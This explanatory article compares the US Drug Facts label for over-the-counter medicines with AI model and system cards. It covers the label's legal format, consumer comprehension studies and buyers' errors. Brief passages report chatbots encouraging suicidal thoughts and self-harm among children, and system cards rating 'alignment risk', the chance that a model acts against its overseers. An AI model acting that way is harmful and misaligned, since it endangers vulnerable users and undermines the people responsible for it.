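# Drug Facts labels as a template for AI model disclosure: what a fixed consumer label can and cannot convey

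## What is a Drug Facts label, and why compare it with AI documents?

A Drug Facts label is the printed panel that US law requires on every over-the-counter (OTC) medicine, which people can buy without a prescription. The headings, their order and much of the wording are the same on a bottle of cough syrup as on a bottle of sunscreen, which counts as a drug in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced this fixed format in *Over-The-Counter Human Drugs; Labeling Requirements* (1999), with the stated aim of helping consumers read and understand labels so that they could use the products safely. The format now covers more than 100,000 products, according to National Consumers League's *Understand your OTC Drug Facts labels*.

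AI companies publish documents called model cards and system cards, which describe what a system is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. These documents have no common format, and some run to hundreds of pages. Since at least 2021, doctors, researchers and politicians have compared them with the labels on food and medicine, or asked for something closer to those labels.

FDA's consumer guide, *The Over-the-Counter Drug Facts Label*, stresses reading the label because people can take over-the-counter medicines without seeing a doctor. The label therefore has to replace much of a doctor's advice, for a reader who has no medical training and may be reading it in a shop while unwell.

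### The headings in their legal order

The current rule, *Labeling Requirements for Over-the-Counter Drugs*, is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It sets out a title and eight headings, the last of which is optional. The table's examples come from Haleon's *Advil Tablets Safety Information*, which contains the 2024 label for Advil, a common brand of the painkiller ibuprofen.

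| Heading | What goes under it | On the Advil label |
|---|---|---|
| Drug Facts | The title, which appears again with "(continued)" on any further panel | Two panels |
| Active ingredient | The name and amount of each substance that produces the effect | Ibuprofen, 200 mg in each tablet |
| Purpose | The type of drug, or its main action | Pain reliever/fever reducer |
| Uses | The symptoms or diseases that the product treats or prevents | Minor aches and pains from seven causes, such as toothache and the common cold; fever |
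| Warnings | Who should not take it, who should ask first, what to watch for | Three alerts, then the subheadings below |
| Directions | How much to take, how often, and at what age | From age 12, one tablet every 4 to 6 hours, or two if one does not work; at most six in 24 hours unless a doctor directs otherwise |
| Other information | Storage, and the content of certain ingredients such as sodium | Store at 20–25°C |
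| Inactive ingredients | Everything else in the product, for most drugs in alphabetical order | 18 substances, from acetylated monoglycerides to white wax |
| Questions or comments? | A telephone number (optional) | A toll-free line |

(FDA's consumer guide has inactive ingredients ahead of other information. The rule has them in the order above.)

On the Advil label the warnings take up more room than everything else put together. They open with alerts about particular dangers, in this case allergic reactions, stomach bleeding, and heart attack and stroke. After the alerts come five subheadings, whose wording the rule fixes:

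- "Do not use" is for absolute prohibitions. The rule reserves it for people who should not take the product whatever a doctor might advise, or who should not take it without an earlier diagnosis. For Advil it covers anyone who has had an allergic reaction to another pain reliever or fever reducer, and anyone about to have heart surgery or just out of it.
- "Ask a doctor before use if you have" introduces existing conditions and symptoms. High blood pressure, kidney disease and asthma are all on the Advil list.
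- "Ask a doctor or pharmacist before use if you are" is mainly for interactions with other drugs and with food. People who take aspirin to prevent a heart attack need this one, because ibuprofen can reduce aspirin's benefit.
- "When using this product" covers side effects to expect and things to avoid, such as alcohol or driving. Advil's entry is a single line about taking the tablets with food or milk if they upset the stomach.
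- "Stop use and ask a doctor if" is followed by signs that something has gone wrong. For Advil these include black stools, chest pain and slurred speech, as well as pain that lasts more than 10 days or a fever that lasts more than three.

A warning about pregnancy and breast-feeding comes next, and then one about keeping the product away from children.

This arrangement sorts dangers by what the reader should do about them. Stomach bleeding, for example, appears as an alert describing who is at higher risk, as a reason to ask a doctor first, and as a set of symptoms that mean the reader should stop taking the drug. Nearly all the numbers in the warnings are also thresholds for acting or taking more care: age 60, three alcoholic drinks a day, 10 days of pain, 20 weeks of pregnancy. The label contains no estimate of how likely the harms are. A 65-year-old can learn from it that the chance of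 severe stomach bleeding is higher at that age, but not whether it is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

A fixed format also allows the content to change. FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, an example with older wording, mentions heart attack and stroke in one line under "When using this product", and only for long-term continuous use. By 2024, the Advil label had a separate alert about this danger near the top of its warnings, with a note that these events can be fatal. The special pregnancy warning, which used to apply to the last three months, now starts at 20 weeks. The headings are the same in both versions, so a returning buyer still knows where to look but may not know that the warnings have changed.

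### How it differs from food and prescription labels

People who want labels for AI often have in mind the Nutrition Facts label on food, which is mostly a list of quantities. FDA's *How to Understand and Use the Nutrition Facts Label* uses a frozen lasagna as its example. A one-cup serving has 280 calories and 850 mg of sodium. The sodium is 37% of the Daily Value, a reference amount for one day. FDA's rule of thumb is that 5% or less is low and 20% or more is high. Because every product uses the same scale, a shopper can compare two lasagnas and pick the less salty one.

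The Nutrition Facts panel leaves the decision to the shopper, though. FDA says the serving size reflects what people typically eat and is not a recommendation, whereas the "Directions" on a drug label give a recommended dose and an upper limit. Nutrition Facts also has no heading for people who should avoid the food, or for signs that someone should stop eating it.

Prescription drugs come with a third kind of document, the prescribing information, which many people know as the package insert. According to FDA's *Prescribing Information Resources*, drug companies write it for doctors, pharmacists and nurses. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines* describes its usual modern form as a concise summary called Highlights, followed by a table of contents and up to 17 numbered sections. These include material that the OTC panel leaves out, such as rates of side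 effects, results from animal studies, and the design and outcome of the clinical trials. FDA reviews the text together with the drug and will not approve the drug until the agency and the company agree on the wording.

The seventeenth section of the insert lists what the professional should tell the patient. So the long document is written for a trained reader, who will pick out what matters for one person and put it into ordinary words. Some prescription drugs also have a separate leaflet for patients, but many do not. A buyer of Advil has the panel and, if they think to ask, a pharmacist.

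### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a document in which a developer describes one AI model's intended uses, test results and known limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the idea out of concern that people were using trained models with no way to find out beforehand how they might fail. Mitchell and colleagues meant the cards to be short, a page or two according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), and gave two narrow examples, a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections they proposed: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations,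 and caveats and recommendations. They expected readers to include policymakers and organizations deciding whether to adopt a model. Some sections have a rough counterpart on a medicine box, most obviously "intended use". But they deliberately made the design flexible so that it could suit many kinds of model, whereas FDA specified the format of the Drug Facts label down to the size of the bullet points.

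A system card is a longer document on an AI product as released, including its safety tests and safeguards. The "system" is the model plus whatever the company has built around it, such as filters on what users can ask for. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalizing the concept, on the argument that risk arises from data, model and product together, so that a card about the model alone is not enough. Here too the developer is the author. One recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the company behind the Claude chatbot. Its executive summary reports on tests from before the release, beginning with those that Anthropic's own policy on severe risks calls for. Anthropic rates the model's "alignment risk", roughly the danger that it acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet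 models. In a later card Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests, among them ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A safety researcher, a regulator or a corporate security team can do something with statements like these. A parent who wants to know whether a 13-year-old should be using the chatbot can do very little with them. (Anthropic also posts shorter summaries (2026) of its system cards.)

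### Who has made the comparison

Four US senators, Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford and Democrats Brian Schatz and Chris Coons, had parents like that in mind when they wrote to eight AI companies in December 2025. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2025) lists the recipients as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Luka, Character.AI and xAI. The senators cited reports of chatbots encouraging suicidal thoughts and self-harm among children, and described model and system cards as "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models."

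After the word "closest", the letter in Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies* criticizes the cards. It says they can be inconsistent or insufficient, can lack standardization, and may come out later than the product. Developers decide for themselves which releases count as major, sometimes without explanation, and may leave a card without an update while the public is still using the model. The senators asked for answers to their questions by January 8, 2026.

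The comparison with food fits their letter rather badly. They wanted families and educators to be able to judge which uses are appropriate, and the harms they described affected particular people in particular circumstances. Nutrition Facts has no place for that kind of information, but a Drug Facts label has several, including "do not use", "ask a doctor before use" and "stop use".

In *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (2024), Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT had already argued that AI systems in health care should carry responsible-use labels modeled on those for prescription drugs. The headline of MIT News' *3 Questions* (2024), an interview with Ghassemi, was "Should we label AI systems like we do prescription drugs?" Radiologists had raised food labels as a possible model in ACR Bulletin's *AI Transparency* (2021). They reasoned that developers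 typically validate a medical AI tool for one decision, in one population and setting, and that users need a clear warning not to go beyond it.

A prescription-style label makes sense for an AI system in a hospital, where a trained person stands between the system and the patient. Most people who use a chatbot at home have no such person. They are more like someone buying Advil, who needs to know without help whether the product is suitable for them, how to use it and when to stop. The over-the-counter (OTC) label therefore seems a reasonable one to compare with AI documents.

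A chatbot is harder to label than a drug like Advil, which has one active ingredient, a maximum daily dose and a list of uses that fits in a few lines. People can use the general-purpose model behind a chatbot for a very wide range of tasks, and Ghassemi acknowledged in the interview that this flexibility makes some of a label's usual contents less informative.

Whether the drug label is a good template for AI therefore depends on whether a fixed format helps readers understand what they are using, and whether it can include what matters about an AI system. It could easily do one without the other, since people might fully understand a short label that omits the failure that ends up harming them.

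## What stands behind the Drug Facts label?

FDA usually decides most of what a Drug Facts label says, including the permitted uses, warnings and doses, before a company prints it. For some drugs, the company must also first show, in studies with ordinary consumers, that people can follow the label without a doctor. The fixed layout is the most visible part of this system and the easiest to copy.

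### The 1999 rule

Before 1999, the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already required mandatory label information to be in terms "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual" under the usual conditions of purchase and use, but manufacturers had no common layout to follow. When FDA proposed one in 1997, it cited reports of preventable adverse reactions and research showing that labels often lacked the visual cues that help people read and understand them. FDA could also copy the Nutrition Facts panel, which had been on food since 1993 and which consumers and nutritionists had praised.

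The final rule fixed the label's headings and set rules for its typography. Body text must be at least 6-point type (a point is 1/72 of an inch). *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) warns that older people and people with poor sight may struggle to read print that small. FDA's *Labeling OTC Human Drug Products* (2009), a guide for small companies, gives more detail. For example, directions for three or more age groups must go in a table, and the product's trade name may not appear inside the box.

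FDA also supplied a list of "connecting terms", which manufacturers may leave out, and a list of "interchangeable terms", which let them swap an official word for a plainer one, such as "doctor" for "physician". An earlier guide, FDA's *Labeling OTC Human Drug Products* (2008), shows a warning before and after conversion. The old warning on cough medicines was a single 32-word sentence that began with "Do not take this product" and ended with an exception for people whose doctor had told them to take it. The new format replaces it with two bullets under "Ask a doctor before use if you have", the first of which is "cough that occurs with too much phlegm (mucus)".

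FDA chose this format partly for psychological reasons. It argued that short sentences in small blocks put less strain on memory, and that people are more willing to start a task they think they can finish. It also expected shoppers to learn where each kind of information was, so they could find it quickly on an unfamiliar product.

FDA had less evidence for the order of the headings, because its own consumer survey found no clear preference. It therefore ordered them by the decisions a buyer has to make. The active ingredient and its purpose come first, to tell the buyer what the product is and what it does. The uses come next, to help the buyer choose a product that fits the problem. Most of the groups that commented on the proposal wanted warnings ahead of directions, so that people could rule out an unsuitable drug while still in the shop. A smaller number thought the directions mattered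 more. FDA put the warnings before the directions because they bear on both choosing and using the drug, whereas the dose matters only after the buyer has chosen it.

Even the wording of the subheadings on a box of Advil came out of a dispute over what pharmacists are competent to help with. Many commenters wanted the label to send buyers to a pharmacist as well as a doctor, since pharmacists are on hand in the shop. Others objected that pharmacists are not trained to diagnose. FDA decided to name pharmacists only in the subheading on interactions, because they know that subject and often have a database to check.

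### Two routes to market

The uses and doses a company may print on the label depend on how the drug reached the market, not on the standard layout. A drug can do so in two ways, according to an FDA notice quoted in Lachman Consultants' *FDA's Interest in Increased Access to OTC Drugs* (2025).

One basis for the Drug Facts label is the monograph, a public rulebook for a whole class of products, such as antacids or cough and cold remedies. It lists the acceptable active ingredients and the conditions for selling them, including uses, warnings and doses. A company that follows the monograph does not need separate approval for its product. Much of the label's content follows from the monograph. For example, FDA explains that the text under "Purpose" must be the monograph's description of the ingredient, if the monograph includes one.

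The monograph for fluoride toothpaste illustrates how far this goes. It gives the concentration of fluoride in parts per million. FDA thought that this might confuse consumers, so it requires manufacturers to convert the figure to a percentage on the label. A company that wants something the monograph does not allow can ask FDA to change it, and FDA has issued final guidance on how to make such a request, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance to assist sponsors in preparing OTC monograph requests*. (RAPS is a professional society for people who work in regulation.)

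The other route is an application for a particular product. By law, the company must submit its own evidence, including tests showing that the drug is safe under the conditions that the proposed labeling prescribes or suggests. FDA therefore judges the drug at a stated dose and for a stated purpose, and the company must return to the agency to add a new purpose. Ibuprofen was approved through this route. FDA traces the late-pregnancy warning on ibuprofen products to their approved applications, whereas the one for aspirin is in a general regulation.

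A buyer cannot tell from the Drug Facts panel which route a product took, and the panel alone has never been proof that FDA had finished reviewing the product. In 1999, FDA applied the format to every over-the-counter drug, including those for which it had neither finished a monograph nor approved an application, and gave that group up to six years to comply. It also refused to exempt homeopathic products, although its policy was ordinarily not to act against those that followed separate guidance.

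### Testing the label on people

When a company wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter, a change known as a switch, the law calls for an assessment of whether the drug is safe without a doctor to choose the patient, set the dose and watch for trouble. FDA can require the company to study the people who will read the label as well as the drug's effects. There are three main kinds of study.

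The label comprehension study normally comes first, so that the company can repair confusing wording before the later tests. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes the method:

1. The company lists the messages that people must understand to use the drug safely. It marks as primary those where a misunderstanding would do the most harm, and sets a target score for each of these in advance.
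2. It recruits a broad sample, including people with no interest in the drug, and gives them a short reading test so that it can report separately on those with low literacy.
3. Participants read the proposed label, perhaps at a research site in a shopping mall, and keep it in front of them while they answer questions.
4. Many of the questions are small stories. In one of FDA's examples John has diabetes and would like to take Drug X, and the participant has to decide whether that is okay. A guess would be right half the time, so the interviewer also asks for the reason.

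FDA is wary of multiple-choice questions that include "talk to a doctor" as an option, because people who don't know the answer tend to choose it.

The company calculates a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true comprehension rates that would fit the sample, and the bottom of that range has to reach the target. So a score of 91% against a target of 90% will usually fail. FDA does not prescribe one target for all drugs, and expects a higher one where a mistake has worse medical consequences.

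A person with diabetes may understand that people with diabetes should not take a drug and still buy it. Companies test for this in self-selection studies, often recruiting extra people who should not use the drug. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) recommends that the interviewer begin with a question like "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" and then ask why. Questions about medical history should wait until the end, since they might give the answer away.

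The company then has to decide which mistakes to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people take part:

| | Drug is suitable for them | Drug is not suitable for them |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to take it | 285 | 30 |
| Decide not to take it | 15 | 70 |

Overall, 89% of these people chose correctly. Among those who decided to take the drug, 90% were right to do so. But of the 100 people who should not have taken it, only 70 decided against it. FDA allows any of these measures as the main result, depending on which mistake is most worrying for the drug, and wants the study plan to name the measure before anyone takes part. Some harmless errors may also count as correct, such as when a 54-year-old who knows the drug is for people aged 55 and over, and who turns 55 within a month, decides to take it.

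An actual use study comes closest to ordinary life. In the usual design Catlin and Brass describe, participants come to a simulated shop, read the package and decide whether to buy. Those who buy take the drug home and keep a diary or answer follow-up surveys about how much they took and how often. Researchers compare these records with the directions and check whether people stopped when the label told them to. Participants who know that a researcher will read their diary may be more careful than usual. Catlin and Brass argue that small departures from the directions are acceptable if they affect neither safety nor benefit, and that strict standards should be reserved for mistakes that could seriously hurt someone.

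Companies complain that they cannot predict where FDA will set those standards. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Stakeholders ask FDA for more clarity, predictability for nonprescription drugs*, reports that the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents manufacturers, told FDA that the agency often lacked transparent criteria for success. The association also wanted FDA to compare consumers' mistakes with those of prescription patients, who also misunderstand instructions and skip doses. The association has an interest in easier tests, but its request is fair because a doctor's involvement does not guarantee correct use.

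### FDA's own label for naloxone

Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose if a bystander gives it in time. Deaths from opioid overdose in the United States doubled between 2010 and 2016, from 21,089 to 42,249, and FDA wanted people to be able to buy naloxone without a prescription. Manufacturers said that the cost and effort of consumer studies were deterring them. FDA therefore wrote a model Drug Facts label and designed the comprehension study itself, for the first time. *FDA initiative for drug facts label for over-the-counter naloxone* (Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes the project.

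The label had to work for a frightened person who might be reading it for the first time while a friend lay unconscious. FDA cut the doctors' prescribing information down to what a buyer needs to choose the product and what a rescuer needs to act, with five steps and a small picture for each. The *CONFER OMB Approval Request Memorandum* describes the first stage of testing, a planned 36 interviews to find weak points in the draft.

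FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* describes the main study, which ran from May to August 2018 and had 710 participants. They included 430 adults who used opioids or knew someone who did, 140 people aged 15 to 17, and 140 adults from the general public. A third of all participants had low literacy. Each person read the label, talked through what they would do if they had to use the product on a friend, and then answered questions about imaginary overdoses.

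FDA had set the highest target, 90%, for calling 911 immediately. The target was 85% for each of the other four steps, and also for getting the first three steps right together. It was 80% for each of two background messages, about what the product is for and how to recognize an overdose.

| Message | Target | Score | Bottom of the 95% range | Score, low literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% | 94.0% | 91.6% |
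| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 94.9% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| Repeat doses as needed | 85% | 93.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| First three steps together | 85% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 67.5% |
| It treats opioid overdose | 80% | 96.5% | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

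The label passed on six of the eight messages and failed on the one FDA considered most important, the step about calling 911. Of the 69 people who got that step wrong, 25 never mentioned calling. The other 44 would have called, but only after waiting to see what happened to their friend.

FDA accepted the label anyway. Its reviewers, who had no direct role in running the study, pointed out that the score was close to the target, that the marking was strict, and that 17 of the 69 mentioned calling 911 when answering a later question. They recommended that manufacturers try better wording for that step, but let them use the existing text if they found nothing better.

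This was probably the right decision with so many people dying, but it also means that FDA does not apply the thresholds automatically. It weighs a missed target against the harm of keeping the drug prescription-only. The scores also depend on how the answers were marked, because they count answers that the researchers classed as "acceptable" as well as fully correct ones. For the message that naloxone treats opioid overdose, only 60.1% of answers were fully correct.

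The model label left a gap for instructions on operating each company's spray or injector, so manufacturers still had work to do. FDA slides on one application to switch a naloxone product to over-the-counter sale list a study in which people used the device in a simulated emergency and a review of safety data from 2016 to 2021. FDA approved another over-the-counter naloxone spray, Rextovy, in June 2026 (FDA, 2026).

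### Misbranding

US law treats a drug with a defective label as "misbranded", even if nothing is wrong with the medicine itself. The grounds FDA cites include a lack of adequate directions for use and required information written in terms that an ordinary person is unlikely to read and understand. A company can therefore break the law with a statement that is true but incomprehensible. Shipping a misbranded drug across state lines is illegal, and the government can go to court to stop the sales or seize the stock. Serious cases can lead to prosecution.

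### When a label is not enough

Many drugs remain prescription-only because no label wording would make them safe to use without a doctor. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) allows a company to sell certain drugs without a prescription if it adds a further safeguard to ensure that people choose or use them correctly. The rule took effect in May 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (2025), which also notes that few drugs had switched from prescription to nonprescription sale in recent years. FDA would like more drugs to switch and asked the public for ideas in *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs; Request for Information*. RAPS reports that the agency has also sought comments on letting a company switch a drug when another company holds the original approval.

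The Drug Facts label thus depends on a product that people can use safely with only the label to guide them, and on an authority outside the company that decides which claims the company may make. The "Uses" heading on a box of Advil is informative partly because the manufacturer cannot add a new use without FDA's agreement. A chatbot developer could adopt the same headings, but it would decide for itself what to write under "Uses" and "Do not use."

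## Do buyers understand and follow the Drug Facts label?

Most people understand a single statement on a Drug Facts label when researchers ask them about it. They make far more mistakes when they have to apply several statements to their own case, and fewer than half say they read the whole label. Much of the evidence comes from studies of particular drugs. FDA tested the layout before requiring it, but mainly measured speed, confidence and preference.

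### FDA's tests of the layout

FDA ran two studies while preparing the 1999 rule, both in eight shopping malls around the country. In Study A, 1,202 shoppers each read a food label and then a cough-and-cold remedy or painkiller label in either the old or the proposed format. Researchers told half of them to expect questions about both labels, which divided their attention, while the other half knew that only the drug label mattered.

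Shoppers got through the new format faster and found it easier to read and understand. They generally preferred it, and those with divided attention felt more confident that they could use it. The old format did not outperform the new one under any condition.

FDA concluded that the new format would also help people make correct decisions about using a product. On correct decisions, however, it reported only that when the label had more visual emphasis, people who were concentrating on it did better than people whose attention was divided. This compares two groups of readers, so it doesn't show how many more people decided correctly with the new format than with the old.

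In Study B, FDA asked 904 shoppers to rank 16 versions of a label from best to worst. The versions covered every combination of four choices: a title ("Medication Facts") or none, warnings before or after directions, active ingredients at the top or bottom, and thick or thin dividing lines. Only the title clearly affected the rankings. Versions with a title had an average rank of 6.67, against 10.33 for those without. For the other three choices, the averages all fell between 8.18 and 8.82, close to the 8.5 expected if shoppers had no preference. The study measured only which labels shoppers preferred and did not test whether a title helps anyone take the right dose.

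Catlin and Brass report that later studies confirmed people find information faster in the new format. They add that nobody tested comprehensively for the best format, or checked whether one format suits every kind of product. Finding information faster helps shoppers, but they can still misjudge whether a warning applies to them.

A fixed format may also have drawbacks. Tong, Raynor and Aslani (2015), in *‘It's all there in black and white’*, interviewed 77 people in Australia and the UK about a similar label that Australia's regulator had proposed. Most liked it, and many expected to learn where to find information on it. One Australian worried that if every medicine looked the same, people would become complacent and miss a difference in dose. A British participant thought such a detailed label might tempt them to skip the leaflet inside the box. Only one person raised each concern, but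 the first is plausible because someone who knows the layout well may assume that they know the contents too.

### How many people read it

In one study that Catlin and Brass review, 48% of people said they always read the usage instructions before taking an over-the-counter painkiller. In another, 42% said they read everything on the label when they took a medicine for the first time, and only 26% said they read the active ingredients. People may well exaggerate how carefully they read, so the true figures could be lower. Eye-tracking research found that shoppers spent less time looking at warnings than at other parts of the package, such as the brand name.

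Part of the problem is that the Drug Facts label is usually on the side or back of the box. Harben, Nathan and colleagues (2020) note in *Leveraging Novel Label Design to Improve Older Consumers' Use of Medications* that shoppers tend to rely on the front.

Buyers may also no longer have the label when they need it. The Drug Facts label goes on the outer package if there is one, and in another study in the review, 80% of participants said they were unlikely to keep the carton after starting the medicine. A person who throws it away no longer has the list of symptoms that mean they should stop, or the limit on how many days to continue.

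Some people read the label but don't follow it. Consumers tend to see over-the-counter drugs as less risky than prescription drugs, and some think they are practically harmless even when taken incorrectly. Others believe they can choose their own dose regardless of the directions, and these people are more likely to exceed the limit. In a study of heartburn drugs, 68% of participants said the labeling had little or no influence on their decision.

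### From single statements to a decision

Companies' label comprehension studies usually produce high scores, partly because participants have the label in front of them and a question that directs them to the right line. Omeprazole, a drug for frequent heartburn, is typical. Catlin and Brass report that 95% of participants understood that the dose was one tablet, and 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days in a row and talk to a health professional before taking it for longer. Scores were similar for lovastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug that its manufacturer, Merck, wanted to sell without a prescription. More than 90% of participants understood what it was for, how much to take and how often, and about 90% understood warnings such as those about pregnancy and liver disease.

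Buyers then have to combine these statements to decide whether and how to take the drug. In *Self-selection and use patterns of over-the-counter omeprazole for frequent heartburn*, Fendrick, Shaw and colleagues followed consumers for three months to see whether they chose and used omeprazole correctly. Interviewers found 1,999 people with heartburn in five shopping malls, and 866 of them decided the product was right for them. In the actual use study of omeprazole that Catlin and Brass describe, 19% of participants failed to meet at least one of the label's six criteria for taking the drug. In the same study, 21% did not keep to the recommended course, and only 5% took more doses than they should have.

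Small error rates on individual criteria add up. If a buyer applies each of six criteria correctly with probability *p*, and mistakes on different criteria are independent, the chance of getting all six right is *p*⁶. With *p* at 95%, only 74% of buyers get everything right. The 81% who met all six omeprazole criteria would correspond to a success rate of about 96.5% on each one. Real mistakes probably cluster in the same people, so the calculation is rough, but it shows how about one buyer in five can make a mistake even when buyers do well on each criterion.

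The lovastatin results are too poor for this explanation to account for them. FDA's reviewers found that, among 209 people who believed they could start taking the drug immediately, only three were correct on every criterion. If there had been six independent criteria, that would mean a success rate of about half on each, yet around nine in ten people understood comparable statements when asked. This is probably because people also had to know facts about themselves, including their level of LDL cholesterol (the "bad" kind), risk factors for heart disease, medical history and other medicines. A person can understand that a drug is for people with cholesterol in a certain range without knowing their own level.

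Merck revised the label and tested it again in a self-selection study called SELECT. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that the study involved more than 1,400 people at 14 sites, in a simulated shop where a pharmacist could answer questions. The labels included a decision tree. About 72% of participants judged correctly whether the drug was suitable for them. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Rejects Merck Statin Mevacor for OTC Status*, roughly a quarter would have taken the pills even though their risk was too low to warrant them.

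In December 2007, FDA's outside advisers voted 11–2 that the study did not show consumers could choose appropriately, and 10–2, with one abstention, against nonprescription sale, MDedge reported. Advisers had turned the drug down twice before.

The scores of 72% and about 1% for the same drug differ largely because they were calculated differently. The 72% covers all participants, including those who rightly decided against the drug, and counts only the final decision. The 1% covers only people who thought they could start the drug right away, and counts them as correct only if they were right about every criterion. Catlin and Brass fairly point out that so many criteria would be a severe test for any form of communication. But someone who takes a drug without meeting one important criterion is not protected by having met the other five.

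### Mistakes with drugs already on sale

Buyers also misunderstand drugs that have passed FDA's review. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is a painkiller that is safe at the labeled dose but can injure the liver above it. Many combination products, such as cold remedies, also contain it, so people can take too much by using two products at once. Catlin and Brass cite a study in which only about 24% of users knew both that their product contained acetaminophen and that they should not take it with another product that did. Participants also kept diaries, and those who lacked this knowledge were more likely to depart from the directions.

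A label can't easily prevent an overdose from taking two products with the same active ingredient. A person can follow the dose on each box exactly and still take twice the safe amount. To avoid this, they have to read the active ingredients on both boxes, but people say that section is one of the parts of the label they read least.

Catlin and Brass cite 2004 research by Shi and colleagues on histamine-2 blockers, heartburn drugs that reduce stomach acid. Of the people who bought them, 54% did not meet the criteria on the label. In a separate study, 43% of women who had bought phenazopyridine, which relieves urinary tract pain, thought it was an antibiotic. A woman with an infection who makes that mistake may feel better while the infection goes untreated.

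These figures don't measure how often people were injured. The 54%, for instance, includes every buyer who didn't meet the label's criteria, whether or not the drug harmed them. Catlin and Brass describe the overall safety record of over-the-counter drugs as outstanding, even though their review documents people misreading and ignoring the labels.

The good safety record of nonprescription drugs is at least partly due to which drugs are chosen. According to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs* (2026), FDA said at a 2026 meeting that a nonprescription drug should have a wide gap between the effective and harmful doses, have little potential for misuse, and treat a condition that people can recognize and manage themselves. A buyer who misreads the label of such a drug will usually come to no harm. The safety record is therefore weaker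 evidence for the label than it looks, and the same format can't be expected to produce the same record on products where mistakes are more dangerous.

### Literacy, age and small print

The average American adult reads at a fifth- to eighth-grade level, roughly that of a child of 10 to 14, and understands health information less well, according to a presentation that the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy transcribed. One analysis of 40 over-the-counter products found their labels too difficult for the average consumer.

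Catlin and Brass report that people with limited health literacy know less about active ingredients. In a simulated test, people with limited health literacy were also more likely to take two acetaminophen products together. Poor eyesight was associated with wrong doses independently of literacy. A panel printed in English may be useless to people who read little or no English.

The evidence on older people is mixed. They process labels more slowly and have lower health literacy on average, but in one study they understood the label as well as younger people did. Catlin and Brass also cite evidence that older people are more engaged when buying medicines and more likely to read the whole label. But *Using change detection to objectively evaluate whether novel over-the-counter drug labels* (Harben, Kashy and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which older people were less likely to report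 using the critical information in the Drug Facts panel. Studies of acetaminophen and of ibuprofen-type painkillers have not found that older people exceed the dose more often.

Older adults preferred labels in 7-point and 10-point type to labels in 4-point type, and understood them better in tests. The legal minimum for body text is 6 points, so these results do not show whether the minimum is large enough, but they do suggest that shrinking the type to fit more words would be a mistake.

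### Moving warnings to the front

If shoppers look mainly at the front of the box, the most important warnings could go there. Harben and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 68 people aged 65 or over, who answered yes-or-no questions about packages on a computer. On the standard label, participants found the active ingredient fairly quickly and accurately, but they were slow to find warnings and often got them wrong. Highlighting the warnings and moving them to the front each improved performance.

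Participants in that experiment had to look for the information. Most people in a shop are not looking for warnings, so the 2021 experiments by Harben and colleagues tested what older adults notice when they are not searching for health information. A screen showed a package for about a quarter of a second, went blank for a moment, and then showed the same package with one element missing. This cycle repeated until the participant spotted the difference or 18 seconds had passed. Most of the changes involved unimportant details, such as the number of tablets, so that participants had no reason to concentrate on health information.

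The researchers ran the experiment with 60 people, then repeated it using new mock brands with another 57, who had less education on average. The table gives the average time participants took to find a change to a warning, counting only the changes they found.

| Position of the warning | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Drug Facts panel, standard package | 11.2 seconds | 12.6 seconds |
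| Drug Facts panel, standard package, highlighted | 9.6 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Front of the package | 6.6 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Front of the package, highlighted | 5.7 seconds | 8.2 seconds |

(In the second experiment, the highlighted versions lost only their highlighting and kept the words.)

Putting the warning on the front saved around four seconds, considerably more than highlighting did. But the new box of warnings drew some attention away from the active ingredient. In the first experiment, participants noticed 78.5% of changes to the active ingredient on ordinary packages and 72% on packages with the box. In the second, they noticed about as many changes with the box as without it, but took longer to notice them.

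People also easily overlook the Drug Facts panel. The second group noticed only 49% of changes to the active ingredient there, compared with 74% of those on the front of the package, where the print is larger.

These experiments could show whether participants noticed a warning, but not whether they would have understood it or bought something else. They did show that words on a package compete for the reader's attention as well as for space.

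### Warnings that nobody tested

Because of that competition, each new warning should be justified. Catlin and Brass complain that experts and officials frequently recommend new warnings without testing them on consumers. As a result, there is little evidence on whether many of the warnings work, or on how a longer label affects readers' chances of finding the line they need.

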